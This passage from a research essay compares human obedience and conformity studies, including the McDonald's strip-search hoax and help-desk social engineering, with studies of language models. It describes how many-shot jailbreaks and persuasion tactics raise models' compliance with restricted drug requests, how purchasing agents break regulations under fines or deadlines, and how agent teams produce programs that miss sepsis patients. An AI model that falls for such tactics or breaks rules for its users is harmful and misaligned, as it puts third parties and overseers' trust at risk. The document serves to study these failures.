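Anil's result differs most clearly from Asch's in what happens as the number of shots or opponents grows. Converting Asch's error rates to L puts the two results on the same scale. L is 3.3 with one opponent and 1.1 with three. A power law through those two points predicts that about 78% of answers would be wrong with fifteen opponents, but Asch found 31%.

Asch's explanation was that three people who agree already stand for what anybody would see, so a fourth adds nothing. Some later psychologists disagreed, including Bibb Latané, who ran the bystander experiments with Darley. He proposed that social influence grows as a power of the number of people, with an exponent below one. Many-shot jailbreaking follows the same kind of law. But Latané's law fitted Bond's pooled experiments no better than a straight line did for groups of two or more.

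Part of the difference may come from the range of numbers that researchers have tested. No psychologist has tested a person against 250 unanimous strangers, and people may well become suspicious long before that. Bond suggests that suspicion could explain why private conformity fell as groups grew in the four face-to-face experiments that measured it. In the models' version of Asch's experiment, influence levelled off after five participants, much as it did for people. Additional reported opinions can therefore stop adding influence on a model while additional examples of an assistant's replies continue to add it, although nobody has tested both on the same questions.

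### Whose example is it?

People care who sets the example. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a Bosnian replication of Asch's experiment in which people conformed more to members of their own group than to outsiders. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker presents the examples as an assistant's earlier replies, so the model reads what looks like a record of its own conduct rather than a group's. The human equivalent would be someone with no memory who is handed a forged diary of his misdeeds and asked what he will do next.

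This looks more like consistency with oneself than conformity. Earlier acts also seem to have made later ones easier for the killers at Józefów and in Rwanda. But those people had really committed the earlier acts, and some had grown numb or needed to excuse them. The model did not write the earlier answers in its prompt, so it has no past act to justify.

There is some evidence that it matters whether the examples look like the model's own replies. Chat models learn to tell their own turns from the user's by special markers in the text. Ackerman and Panickssery tested the effect of having the company running the model remove these markers from users' input, so that attackers had to make up their own. This alone stopped the jailbreaks on three of the four question sets. But some of the effect remained in the underlying probabilities, and models will also continue a list of translations that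 has no assistant in it, so they also follow patterns that they have no reason to treat as their own.

The single refusal that Chen and colleagues added looks much like Asch's ally. It cut the attack's success rate to 4.2% when it came at the end of the prompt, but the rate was still 58% when the refusal came at the beginning, before all the examples of compliance. Asch's ally similarly lost his effect when he gave correct answers first and then joined the majority. But people felt warmly towards the ally and said he gave them confidence, whereas the refusal may work simply because it is the most recent example of how to answer.

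### Does the example change what seems approved?

The sign about past thefts gave visitors no reason to think that stealing wood was acceptable. If it worked as Cialdini believes, it changed what they thought other people did but not their view of right and wrong. Some of Asch's students came to believe that the group was correct, while others only acted as if they did.

The best evidence for language models comes from their internal activity. Chen and colleagues recorded this activity in two small models as they read the same harmful request after one, two, four, eight or sixteen bad examples. After one example, it resembled the activity that harmful requests usually produce. With each increase, it moved closer to the pattern for harmless requests, and by sixteen it clearly fell within that pattern. This suggests that the models had stopped treating the request as harmful, which would make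 them more like the students who decided they had misjudged the lines than like the visitor who knows he is stealing.

But safety training teaches a model to refuse requests it recognises as harmful, so the same activity may reflect whether it is about to refuse. In that case the drift would show only that the model had become more likely to comply, which is already clear from its replies. Researchers would need to separate recognising harm from being about to refuse, for instance by finding requests that a model recognises as harmful but answers anyway. They could also ask the model, after the bad examples, whether it ought to refuse the request. Asch learned a good deal by interviewing his students after the group had stopped giving answers, but the model would still have all the examples in its context, and they could affect its answer to this question too.

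## The strip-search telephone calls and help-desk deception

A caller with a good story can mislead a person about their situation, much as many-shot jailbreaking gives a model a false record of what has already happened. On 9 April 2004 a man called a McDonald's restaurant in Mount Washington, Kentucky, and said he was a police officer investigating a theft. Over the next four hours he got an assistant manager and her fiancé to strip, detain and abuse an 18-year-old employee.

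### Four hours in Mount Washington

*McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn* (Acree, 2009) gives the facts as the Kentucky Court of Appeals accepted them. Louise Ogborn had finished her afternoon shift and agreed to work another. Shortly before five o'clock, the assistant manager, Donna Summers, answered a call from a man who described a young woman who he said had stolen a purse. Summers thought the description fitted Ogborn. The caller told Summers to let Ogborn choose between being searched in the office and being arrested and searched at the police station. Ogborn spoke to him and agreed to be searched in the office. On his instructions, Summers had her undress bit by bit and took her clothes and phone out of the room. Another assistant manager gave Ogborn an apron to cover herself and went back to work.

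Summers had a busy restaurant to run, so the caller asked for a man to watch Ogborn. She fetched a cook, Jason Bradley, who talked to the caller for several minutes, told Summers in strong language that the situation was unacceptable, and went back to work without doing anything more. The caller then asked Summers whether she was married, and had her send for her fiancé, Walter Nix, who did not work there. Nix followed the caller's instructions for nearly two hours, hitting Ogborn and eventually sexually assaulting her. Summers looked in only briefly and did not learn of the assault until later.

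After Nix left, Summers handed the phone to Thomas Simms, a 58-year-old maintenance man, who also refused. According to ABC News' *Strip-Search Case Closed?* (2006), Simms told Summers what the caller was asking him to do. She then called her manager, who had been asleep, not on another line all along as the caller had claimed.

Nix pleaded guilty to sexual abuse, sexual misconduct and unlawful imprisonment, and received a five-year sentence. McDonald's fired Summers, who got probation after an Alford plea, in which a defendant admits no guilt but accepts that the evidence is enough for a conviction. Police charged a Florida prison guard with making the call, but a jury acquitted him on every count, and the caller was treated as unknown in the later civil case. The jury in that case awarded Ogborn about $1.1 million in compensation from McDonald's and $5 million in punitive damages. It also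 awarded Summers $1.1 million because the company had failed to warn her, and appeal judges later reduced that award to $500,000.

Hoax calls of this kind began in 1994, and according to the judges, more than 30 succeeded at McDonald's restaurants alone. Counts that include other businesses exceed 70 calls in 30 states. In Phoenix, a caller got a Taco Bell manager to pick out a customer and strip-search her. Managers who hung up had less reason to report the call, so we can't use these figures to estimate what share of people would have complied.

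### How the call worked

The caller claimed an authority that Summers could check only by stepping outside the conversation, for instance by ringing the local police. ABC News' *McDonald's Response* prints the company's instructions, which told staff that no real police force would ask for such a search and that they should take the caller's name and number and ring the local police at once. None of the employees ABC interviewed remembered seeing the warning, and the appeal judges noted that McDonald's trained its staff to cooperate with the police. The caller also discouraged the most obvious check, a call to the manager, by claiming that she already knew. Nobody called her for four hours, and when someone did, the call exposed him.

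The caller first asked Summers to have a suspected thief empty her pockets, which a manager might have thought reasonable without any prompting. Each later demand went only a little further than the one before, much like Milgram's 15-volt steps. By the time he wanted a man to guard the nearly naked teenager, Summers could hardly object without asking herself why she had taken the girl's clothes away.

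Isolation affected everyone involved. Ogborn was in a small office with no clothes or phone, and believed the door was locked. The others each knew only part of what was happening. Summers left Nix alone with Ogborn, and her colleague was running the restaurant. Only the caller knew everything he had asked for.

The caller stayed on the line throughout, so he could answer doubts as they arose, and whoever held the phone had no time to think. He needed only one person at a time, so he could also use the open line to replace anyone who refused. Two of the four people he tried to use that evening said no.

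By posing as a police officer, the caller also took over responsibility for the acts he ordered. Summers told ABC that she thought she was doing what she was supposed to do. Nix later testified that he believed he was following an officer's orders, and that the caller "had control of his mind".

Obedience fell sharply when Milgram's experimenter left the room, so it is surprising that this worked by telephone. The Mount Washington caller could not see whether anyone did as he asked, and Summers could have waited ten minutes and told him that she had searched Ogborn. Compliance, in Kelman's sense, should fade without surveillance, so her obedience suggests that she believed the caller and thought the search legitimate.

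### Was it a norm they held?

If Summers believed the caller, she may not have thought she was breaking any rule when she began the search. The story changed her beliefs about the facts but not her values. She became distressed when she learned that she had been helping a criminal and not the police. Such prompt distress, unlike Calley's late remorse, is good evidence that she already held the norm.

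But the caller's story explains only part of what Summers did. It is hard to see why a real investigation would need an employee's fiancé to guard an undressed suspect for two hours. Surveillance video shows Ogborn in tears, and she says she begged Summers to let her out. Summers denies this, but the judges accepted that Ogborn had objected continuously. They also thought lapses in Summers's judgment might account for some of her injury. I think Summers's part began as an honest mistake and moved towards a situational override as she saw more evidence against the story.

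Nix's case is different because a story about a stolen purse couldn't make a sexual assault look like police work. He may have held the norm against sexual assault and somehow let the caller judge for him, as he claimed, or he may have welcomed permission to break it. Other calls also led to sexual assaults, so something peculiar to Nix can't be the whole explanation. But a caller who can dismiss anyone who refuses will tend to end up with the people most willing to comply.

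The experts at the civil trial agreed in attributing the events to a strong human instinct to obey perceived authority. That does not explain why Bradley and Simms refused the same caller. They may have found it easier to refuse because they came into the office late and had not taken any of the earlier steps, but Nix also came in late and he obeyed.

Their refusals had different effects. Bradley told Summers that the situation was wrong, but Summers carried on with someone else. By Summers's account, Simms told her exactly what the man wanted, which led her to the other telephone call that ended the hoax. The judges also credit several other employees with recognising the fraud. Someone who refuses and reports the details gives the next person something to check, whereas someone who just leaves, as some of the soldiers at My Lai did, may only be replaced.

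### Nurses and a doctor's voice

The psychiatrist Charles Hofling had staged a similar deception in a hospital four decades earlier. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug whose label set a daily maximum of 10. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived, in about ten minutes. The drug was a harmless pill invented for the study. It was not on the ward's approved list, and hospital rules forbade giving medicine on a telephoned order.

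Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, and a hidden observer stopped them before they reached the patient. Only one nurse questioned who the caller was. When Hofling's team described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 31 said they would refuse. The comparison is loose because these were different people, most of them students, but the difference resembles the gap between what Milgram's audiences predicted and what his participants did.

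In interviews afterwards, about half of the obedient nurses said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed, but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. Darley and Batson's seminarians seem to have split in a similar way. The nurses who noticed were deferring to the doctor's expertise. That is not quite the same as handing him the responsibility, although his promise to sign the form invited them to do that too.

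The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and grew annoyed if a nurse refused. People on the ward therefore broke the written rule routinely, and breaking it again would not have felt like a warning sign. Because the norm had already eroded in practice, Hofling's result is weaker evidence of people overriding a norm they still hold than the figure of 21 out of 22 suggests.

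In 1977 Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with another excessive order but changed the conditions:

| | Hofling | Rank and Jacobson |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor the nurses had never met | Used the name of a real doctor they knew |
| Drug | Unknown to them | Valium |
| Colleagues | Nobody available to ask | Free to consult |
| Went to give the overdose | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

The samples are small, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the compliance rate runs from about 77% to nearly 100% for Hofling's nurses and from about 1% to 35% for the later ones. The later nurses knew the doctor, which should have made refusing harder, so compliance probably fell because they knew the drug, talked to colleagues, or both. Rank and Jacobson changed all these conditions at once, so their study cannot separate the effects.

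A more recent experiment suggests that having others to consult does not reliably stop people from obeying a wrong order. In 2020 Delaloye and colleagues put 48 teams of professionals through a simulated emergency with a child patient, in which an actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong drug treatment. Team members could talk to one another, but half of the teams followed the order. Obedience was more common in teams whose members challenged each other poorly, and when the actor was more domineering. These are associations, and nobody's life was at stake.

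### Passwords for the asking

Social engineering means deceiving people to get access, money or information. Its most expensive recent form targets the help desks that reset employees' passwords. AttackCost's *Scattered Spider* summarises a warning by the FBI and CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, about a criminal group of that name. The group's members posed as employees and persuaded help-desk staff to reset passwords and move the second login check to devices the group controlled.

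In August 2023 hackers broke into the systems of Clorox, the American bleach maker. Clorox later sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) describes the complaint, which includes partial transcripts of three calls. In one, the caller says he has no password and cannot connect, and the agent immediately offers him one. Clorox alleges that staff did this repeatedly without asking for an employee number or a manager's name. The company puts its losses at $380 million, about $50 million for the clean-up and the rest because it could not ship products to shops.

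Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, that it had performed them reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. A California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation in March 2026 but let most of the case go ahead (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The loss figure comes from Clorox, whose lawyers also chose which parts of the calls to quote.

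Even taking the transcripts at face value, it isn't clear that the caller got the agents to drop a rule they normally followed. CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication* quotes Clorox as saying that it had given Cognizant "straight-forward procedures" for checking who was calling, so the agents presumably had access to the rule. If they skipped the check for everyone, the hacker benefited from a bad habit, as Dr Smith did. If they normally made it and he talked them out of it, that would be much closer to an override. Recordings of ordinary calls from the same month would help settle the question. Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering specialist quoted by Insurance Journal, said that if the hacker only had to ask, that was negligence and not social engineering, though she wanted to see the full transcripts first.

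Scattered Spider's other victims include Transport for London, which runs the city's public transport. *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs, 2026) reports that two men aged 18 and 20 admitted to the August 2024 attack. Each received five and a half years in prison, according to *‘Selfish Bravado’ Behind TfL Cyber-Attack, Judge Says as Pair Jailed* (Poireault, 2026). *Hackers Who Threatened to 'Nuke' TfL Access in £29 Million Cyberattack Jailed* (IBTimes UK, 2026) puts the damage at £29 million. American prosecutors allege that the older man and others in the group carried out 120 intrusions between 2022 and 2025, and that victims paid at least $115 million in ransoms. The group also bought stolen passwords and broke into suppliers, so neither total measures the harm from help-desk deception alone.

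### The closest human counterpart to a jailbreak

An attacker who talks a chatbot out of a refusal is in much the same position as these callers. He is a stranger with a false story, and his target is there to help. Help-desk staff get people back into their accounts, nurses carry out doctors' orders, and McDonald's had taught its staff to cooperate with the police. Developers likewise train chatbots to be useful to whoever is typing. None of them can distrust everyone. A help desk that turned away every caller without a password, for example, could not help people who had forgotten theirs.

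The attacker and the target also both know the rule, so the attacker knows which lie to tell. Staff may not search a colleague's body, so the caller claimed to be a police officer, who might order a search. A help desk may reset a password only for the account's owner, so the hacker claims to be the owner. Someone who wants dangerous information from a chatbot may similarly claim to have a profession that requires it. By contrast, nobody in Milgram's laboratory had to pretend that the learner wanted the shocks, and the soldiers at My Lai could see whom they were shooting.

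The help-desk calls resemble jailbreaks more closely than the strip-search calls do. Resetting a password can be harmless or disastrous depending on who is asking, which the help-desk agent cannot see, and many requests to chatbots are similar. Summers could see Ogborn crying, so the strip-search case is more like a model that keeps complying after the conversation has made the harm plain.

The differences mostly favour people. An employee can hang up and ring back on a number she already has, as Summers eventually did with her manager. A chatbot normally has only its prompt to go on, unless its operator has given it a way to check. It is like Hofling's nurses, who were alone at night when an unknown doctor phoned about an unknown drug. Rank and Jacobson did not vary those conditions one at a time, but researchers could do so with a model by letting it verify the user's identity in some trials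 and consult a second model in others.

A help-desk agent who has been fooled once will probably be suspicious of the next caller with the same story, but a model with fixed weights and no memory treats each attempt as the first, so an attacker can keep trying. The agent's experience protects other people only if someone warns them. The appeal judges found that McDonald's legal department had documented the earlier hoaxes, and that the evidence supported the conclusion that management chose not to warn the restaurants. Each new manager therefore knew no more about the hoax than a chatbot does at the start of a new conversation, and it went on working for ten years. A developer that reads its logs and retrains the model can pass on the lesson to every copy at once. Until then, a story that works on one copy will often work on the others, because the copies don't differ in their thinking as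 Bradley and Simms differed from the other people involved.

Employees can also lose their jobs or go to prison, and their employers can face claims for millions, while a model faces none of these consequences. It's less clear how much the threat of these consequences protects anyone during the call. Summers and Nix could both be prosecuted for what they did, but each thought the man on the telephone had authorised it.

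## Persuasion and workplace pressure tried on language models

The telephone callers who got people to reveal passwords or carry out strip searches relied on rank, urgency and a harmless first request. Robert Cialdini, who ran the Petrified Forest experiment, has sorted tactics like these into seven principles of persuasion. In 2025 he and a team at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania tried all seven on a chatbot. Other researchers have since tested models under subtler workplace pressures, such as a tight budget, a deadline or a task shared by many people.

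### Seven principles of persuasion

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) describe 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug, both of which it was trained to refuse. Each persuasive message had a control with most of the same wording but no persuasion. For example, an appeal to authority named a famous expert, while its control named an unknown person. The model complied with 72.0% of the persuasive messages and 33.3% of the controls.

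*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter follow-up trial. The team tested three models that reason step by step before answering: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They dropped the insults and asked only about six drugs, each from a different category in official lists of regulated substances. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, drug, persuasion principle (seven in all) and version (control or persuasion), for a total of 126,000. Another model graded each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help, and its grades agreed well with those of two human raters. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the controls to 51.3% with persuasion.

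In this table, each pair of figures gives compliance with the control message and then with the persuasive one:

| Principle | What the persuasive message added | Insults, 2025 | Drug instructions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier request, which the model had already granted | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Unity | A claim of kinship or closeness | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |
| Social proof | A claim that many others do the same | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
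| Authority | An expert's name | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Scarcity | A time limit | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
| Liking | Praise | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | A more generous favour | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |

In 2026 compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, significantly in 19. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles by these results, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each one. Wording also mattered in the neutral control messages, which all asked for the same six drugs. Compliance with them ranged from 19% to 57%, a 38-point spread that is wider than the effect of any principle.

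Commitment is also hard to compare with the rest because its control was a single question, while the persuaded model had first answered an easier one in the same conversation. The model may have continued the pattern set by its earlier answer, as models do with the examples in many-shot jailbreaking, without anything like a wish to be consistent. Without commitment, the average gain in 2026 falls from 16 points to about 12.

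It is also unclear how firmly these models held the norm. They gave at least partial help in response to about a third of the neutral messages, and the team had picked drugs on which models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. This choice left room for an effect to appear, but we learn little from it about requests that models always refuse. The effects were uneven. Penn Today, the university's news site, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave instructions for one drug 6% of the time when the request seemed to come from a stranger and 66% when it seemed to come from a close relative.

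Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that newer models comply far less when they detect a tactic, so the researchers had to make some of the pressure less obvious. People react similarly when they notice someone trying to manipulate them. This also weakens the team's claim that anybody can use these tactics without special skill, since people who study persuasion for a living had to adapt their messages to the models.

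### A rule that costs money

The persuasion trials tested whether a stranger could talk a model into helping him, but in an office the pressure to break a rule usually comes from people the model is supposed to serve. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models in the role of purchasing assistant at an imaginary company. The assistant's instructions told it to keep costs down and mentioned a state regulation on buying from suppliers with an environmental certificate. An employee then asked it to choose one of five suppliers of printer toner. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and delivered in seven days, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered in two.

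The least compliant model chose a certified supplier 43.5% of the time and the most compliant 89.5%. These rates are averages over four levels of enforcement and three wordings of the rule. One wording was a command, another only stated that a regulation covered such purchases, and the third said the regulation was not mandatory. The averages overstate the rule-breaking, because a model that buys from an uncertified supplier after reading that it may do so has hardly broken a rule. When the rule was a command and the instructions mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time.

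Some models complied less when they were told that the fine was $2,400 and an audit was unlikely. The cheapest certified supplier cost exactly $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one, so breaking the rule would save money on average unless the company was certain to be caught. With a 10% chance of an audit, for example, it would save $2,400 and expect to pay $240 in fines. Adding the weak fine to the command reduced compliance from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4, though five of the models still complied every time. Gemini returned to 100% when the fine was large and an audit likely. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price.

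The other pressures were tested with the neutral wording, which several models already treated as optional:

- **A manager's permission.** When the instructions said that a manager had given the assistant a free hand in choosing suppliers, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine. A company policy of minimising costs, issued by the board, had an even more reliable effect. It left five of the models at 4% or below whatever the fine.
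- **A peer's example.** News that another company had received a fine raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80% when the fine was weak. News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance significantly in only two models, though some of the others had little room to fall.
- **A deadline.** With a weak fine and an employee in a hurry, every model complied 9% of the time or less. GPT-OSS and Qwen 3.5 Flash, which had complied at least 84% of the time without the deadline, fell to 9% and 0%.

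Learning that a peer was fined could show the model what others do, but it is also evidence that the authorities enforce the rule. The results for peers therefore fit a calculation of risk at least as well as they fit conformity. The Petrified Forest signs, by contrast, said that many people stole but didn't mention anyone being caught.

The deadline recalls the seminarians who hurried past a groaning man, but calling an order urgent doesn't give a model less time to think, so any effect must come from what the deadline means. Here it gave the model a fairly good reason to choose an uncertified supplier, since all the certified ones took a week or more. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the employee wanted brought Qwen back to 100% and GPT-OSS to only 45%, and barely helped several others.

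The rule often still influenced the models after they had broken it. When the employee neutrally asked the assistant to double-check, models that had picked an uncertified supplier often switched to a certified one, and models that had picked a certified supplier kept it 80 to 100% of the time. GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model, did the reverse. A person who corrects himself as soon as a colleague asks whether he is sure probably knew the rule and had let something else outweigh it. The same may be true of the models, although a request to double-check also hints that the answer was wrong.

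### Do the excuses resemble moral disengagement?

Okamoto and colleagues collected 6,743 violations and had another model classify the accompanying explanations. In 96% of cases the assistant mentioned the regulation, usually to say why it was recommending the cheaper supplier anyway. That figure depends on the mix of trials. In the basic trials, without pressure from an employee, the share of violations that did not mention the regulation ranged from 7% to 27% across models. Under pressure it was 8% or less, perhaps because some of the employees' messages had already brought up the regulation.

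Some of the situations would fit Bandura's list of excuses. A model with a manager's permission could put the responsibility on him, and an employee who calls the order a small pilot is playing down the harm. But the classification recorded only whether the assistant mentioned the rule and argued against it, not which excuse it used, so it can't be used to count how often any of Bandura's eight mechanisms appeared.

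In Bandura's theory, excuses matter because they spare people the guilt that would otherwise stop them. Many of the policemen at Józefów avoided calling what they did a crime. The purchasing assistants, by contrast, typically told an employee about the rule and recommended breaking it in the same message. This looks more like a company treating a fine as a business expense than a person avoiding guilt.

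A model's explanation may also have little to do with its choice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, a 2026 study of moral reasoning in 13 models, found that nearly all their justifications belonged to the highest stages of a standard scale of moral development, far above the human average. Some models gave these justifications for choices typical of much lower stages. If models write principled explanations whatever they do, an explanation that mentions the regulation is weak evidence that the regulation influenced the decision.

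Researchers could test whether the excuses affect the models' choices by having the models choose a supplier without explaining, or by removing the excuse from the reasoning before the model chooses. If compliance then recovered, the excuse would be part of the cause, as Bandura's theory requires. If nothing changed, the excuse would have had no effect on the choice. Psychologists have struggled to settle the same question about adolescent bullies because they can't remove an excuse from a child's thinking.

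### Responsibility in a team of agents

Companies increasingly use AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a file system, and some run several agents as a team. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, found that such teams served business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethics and safety. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

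In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. A program that kept to the budget could treat at most 14 patients, so it would miss at least half of the cases. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how far to fall short of each.

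In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a project manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's ability therefore does not predict how much worse it will behave in a team.

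Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act. Latané and Darley had seen this among students who heard someone having a seizure. To look for it in the teams, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and mark whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Adjusting for these behaviours reduced the average sepsis gap by 84%, from 24 points to 4.

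This figure probably overstates how much we have learned. Accounting for testing and noticing reduced the gap only from 24 points to 17, and most of the rest disappeared when the analysis added attempts to fix the problem. Those attempts are so close to the outcome that they explain little about why one team tried to fix the program and another did not. The model that marked the transcripts also had each program's results, which may have biased its marking. In the news task, these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one of the five models.

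The comparison with bystanders is also imperfect. Every student on the intercom heard the seizure, but each programmer got only one piece of the program, and often nobody ran the whole thing, so nobody saw what it would do to patients. Those programmers are more like the McDonald's employees who each knew only part of what the caller had asked for. The agents who discovered the harm and left it to somebody else are closer to the silent bystanders. Still, an agent that sticks to its assigned piece is doing what developers usually want, and Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that agents that take initiative outside their task can cause harm too.

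Giving the agents a group chat or having them review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety requirements with a safety lead. The lead was a programmer responsible for making the whole system safe and allowed to change any part of it. The statement seems to have worked mainly by making the agents more cautious, since it did not lead them to test more.

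### Rank between agents

Unequal status had a smaller effect than sharing the work. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026, *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*) had models play pairs of characters, such as a school principal and a teacher. One character asked the other for something that a model ought to refuse, though some requests were as mild as off-colour jokes. GPT-5 complied with 7.4% of requests from a superior and 5.2% of requests from a subordinate. The difference was 2 to 4 percentage points across the six models, and generally smaller in the larger models of a family. When GPT-5 was instructed not to show any effect of status, it almost stopped complying with anyone.

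These differences are in the direction Milgram would have expected, but they are tiny compared with those he found. The comparison is loose because Milgram's experimenter kept pressing people who had begun to object, while Vijjini and colleagues' characters mostly lacked that kind of authority over a task already under way.

### How stronger models respond

The 2026 persuasion trial used GPT-5 mini, Haiku and Flash, the smaller models in their makers' ranges, so it does not show how the largest ones behave. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested nine models in August 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The door-in-the-face technique is to ask for too much, accept the refusal, and then ask for what one really wanted. In the original 1975 experiment on people, it raised agreement from 16.7% to 50.0%, though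 later studies found a much smaller average effect.

Jordan used 60 questions that asked a model to name the worst offender among a class of real institutions. They were not dangerous, but models often declined to answer. Refusing a more extreme version first had opposite effects on different models:

| Model | Asked directly | After refusing the larger request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
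| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

Jordan also tried the technique on requests that models had refused in public safety tests, most of them for usable things such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13 points. None of the 5,400 replies that followed a refused larger request mentioned a persuasion tactic, so there was no sign that the models that complied less did so because they had recognized the technique.

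Greater ability does not seem to protect models in general. According to *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), conformity in groups of agents did not fall as models became more capable, and the strongest model tested had the largest gap between a team and a single agent in the sepsis task. Developers have released newer models since these trials, and the results may not apply to them.

### Learned from people, or trained to please

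Meincke and colleagues call their models' behaviour "parahuman" and suggest two causes. Models learn from text in which people defer to experts, return favours and make exceptions for relatives, so they may do the same. Developers then reward replies that human raters find polite and cooperative, which may teach a model to give way. Okamoto and colleagues emphasise this later stage, where training to help the user competes with training to respect the law. Both explanations can be true, but they suggest different remedies. A developer could change responses that come from helpfulness training by changing that training, whereas we would expect responses that come from human writing in any model that learned from it.

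Some results favour imitation as an explanation. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model became more likely to comply when they cited a survey of people who thought it should, but that citing a survey of AIs had no effect. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that models deferred more to supposed human experts than to friends or other models, even on ethical questions. But trusting experts is often sensible, so models could do this without imitating people. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that models chose less moral actions when a dilemma included unpleasant but irrelevant details. It suggests that this may be because their training text contains few accounts of people behaving well in difficult conditions, though nobody has checked.

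Models have also been trained on text about the experiments themselves. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave three models a version of Asch's line task. None of the models conformed when the prompt did not name the experiment. When it did, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B conformed in 83.3% of the critical trials, while two Llama models still almost never did. When gpt-oss conformed, it typically stated the correct line and then went along with the group. It seems to have been acting out Asch's famous result. When Bose replaced the lines with invented symbols, its conformity rate fell to 39.2%. Experimenters who want to know whether a model responds to pressure as people do therefore have to disguise the experiment, as Milgram did, from a model that may have been trained on the original paper.

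Jordan's results are the best evidence that models don't simply imitate people. The models were presumably trained on much the same accounts of how people bargain, yet refusing a large request made some more likely to grant a smaller one and others less likely. The direction of the effect must depend on something that differs between model families. That can't be the developer alone, because Anthropic made both Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5.

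Comparisons of models before and after assistant training suggest that both explanations are partly right. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined the internal components that make Llama 3.1 8B agree with a user's stated opinion. Most of these components existed before assistant training, but the ten strongest of one kind had more than twice as much effect after it. According to *Whose Norms?* (2026), this training pushed Llama towards the user's preferences but DeepSeek and Mistral towards social norms. The tendency may therefore come from the training text, while assistant training determines its strength and sometimes its direction.

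Vijjini and colleagues concluded that the effect of status comes mainly from the first stage of training, because it was about the same in two versions of a model that had gone through different later stages. But both versions had already had some training as assistants, so only a comparison with the model before that training could show that the effect was there from the start.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran a better test of a related question. They took two models that differed in both their original training text and their later assistant training, then swapped the assistant training data to get all four combinations. They measured 32 biases known from human psychology, such as sensitivity to how a choice is framed. Models with the same original text had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same assistant training.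 This favours the explanation that models imitate the text they learn from, but the models were small and the biases were errors of judgement rather than rule-breaking.

The same design would work for persuasion. Researchers could take two models that had learned from different text and train both to refuse the same requests. They could then make two versions of each, rewarding one much more than the other for deferring to the user during helpfulness training, and try the same persuasion tactics on all four. Imitation would be the better explanation if the tactics that worked varied with the original text, while competition between helping and refusing would be the better one if they varied with the helpfulness training.

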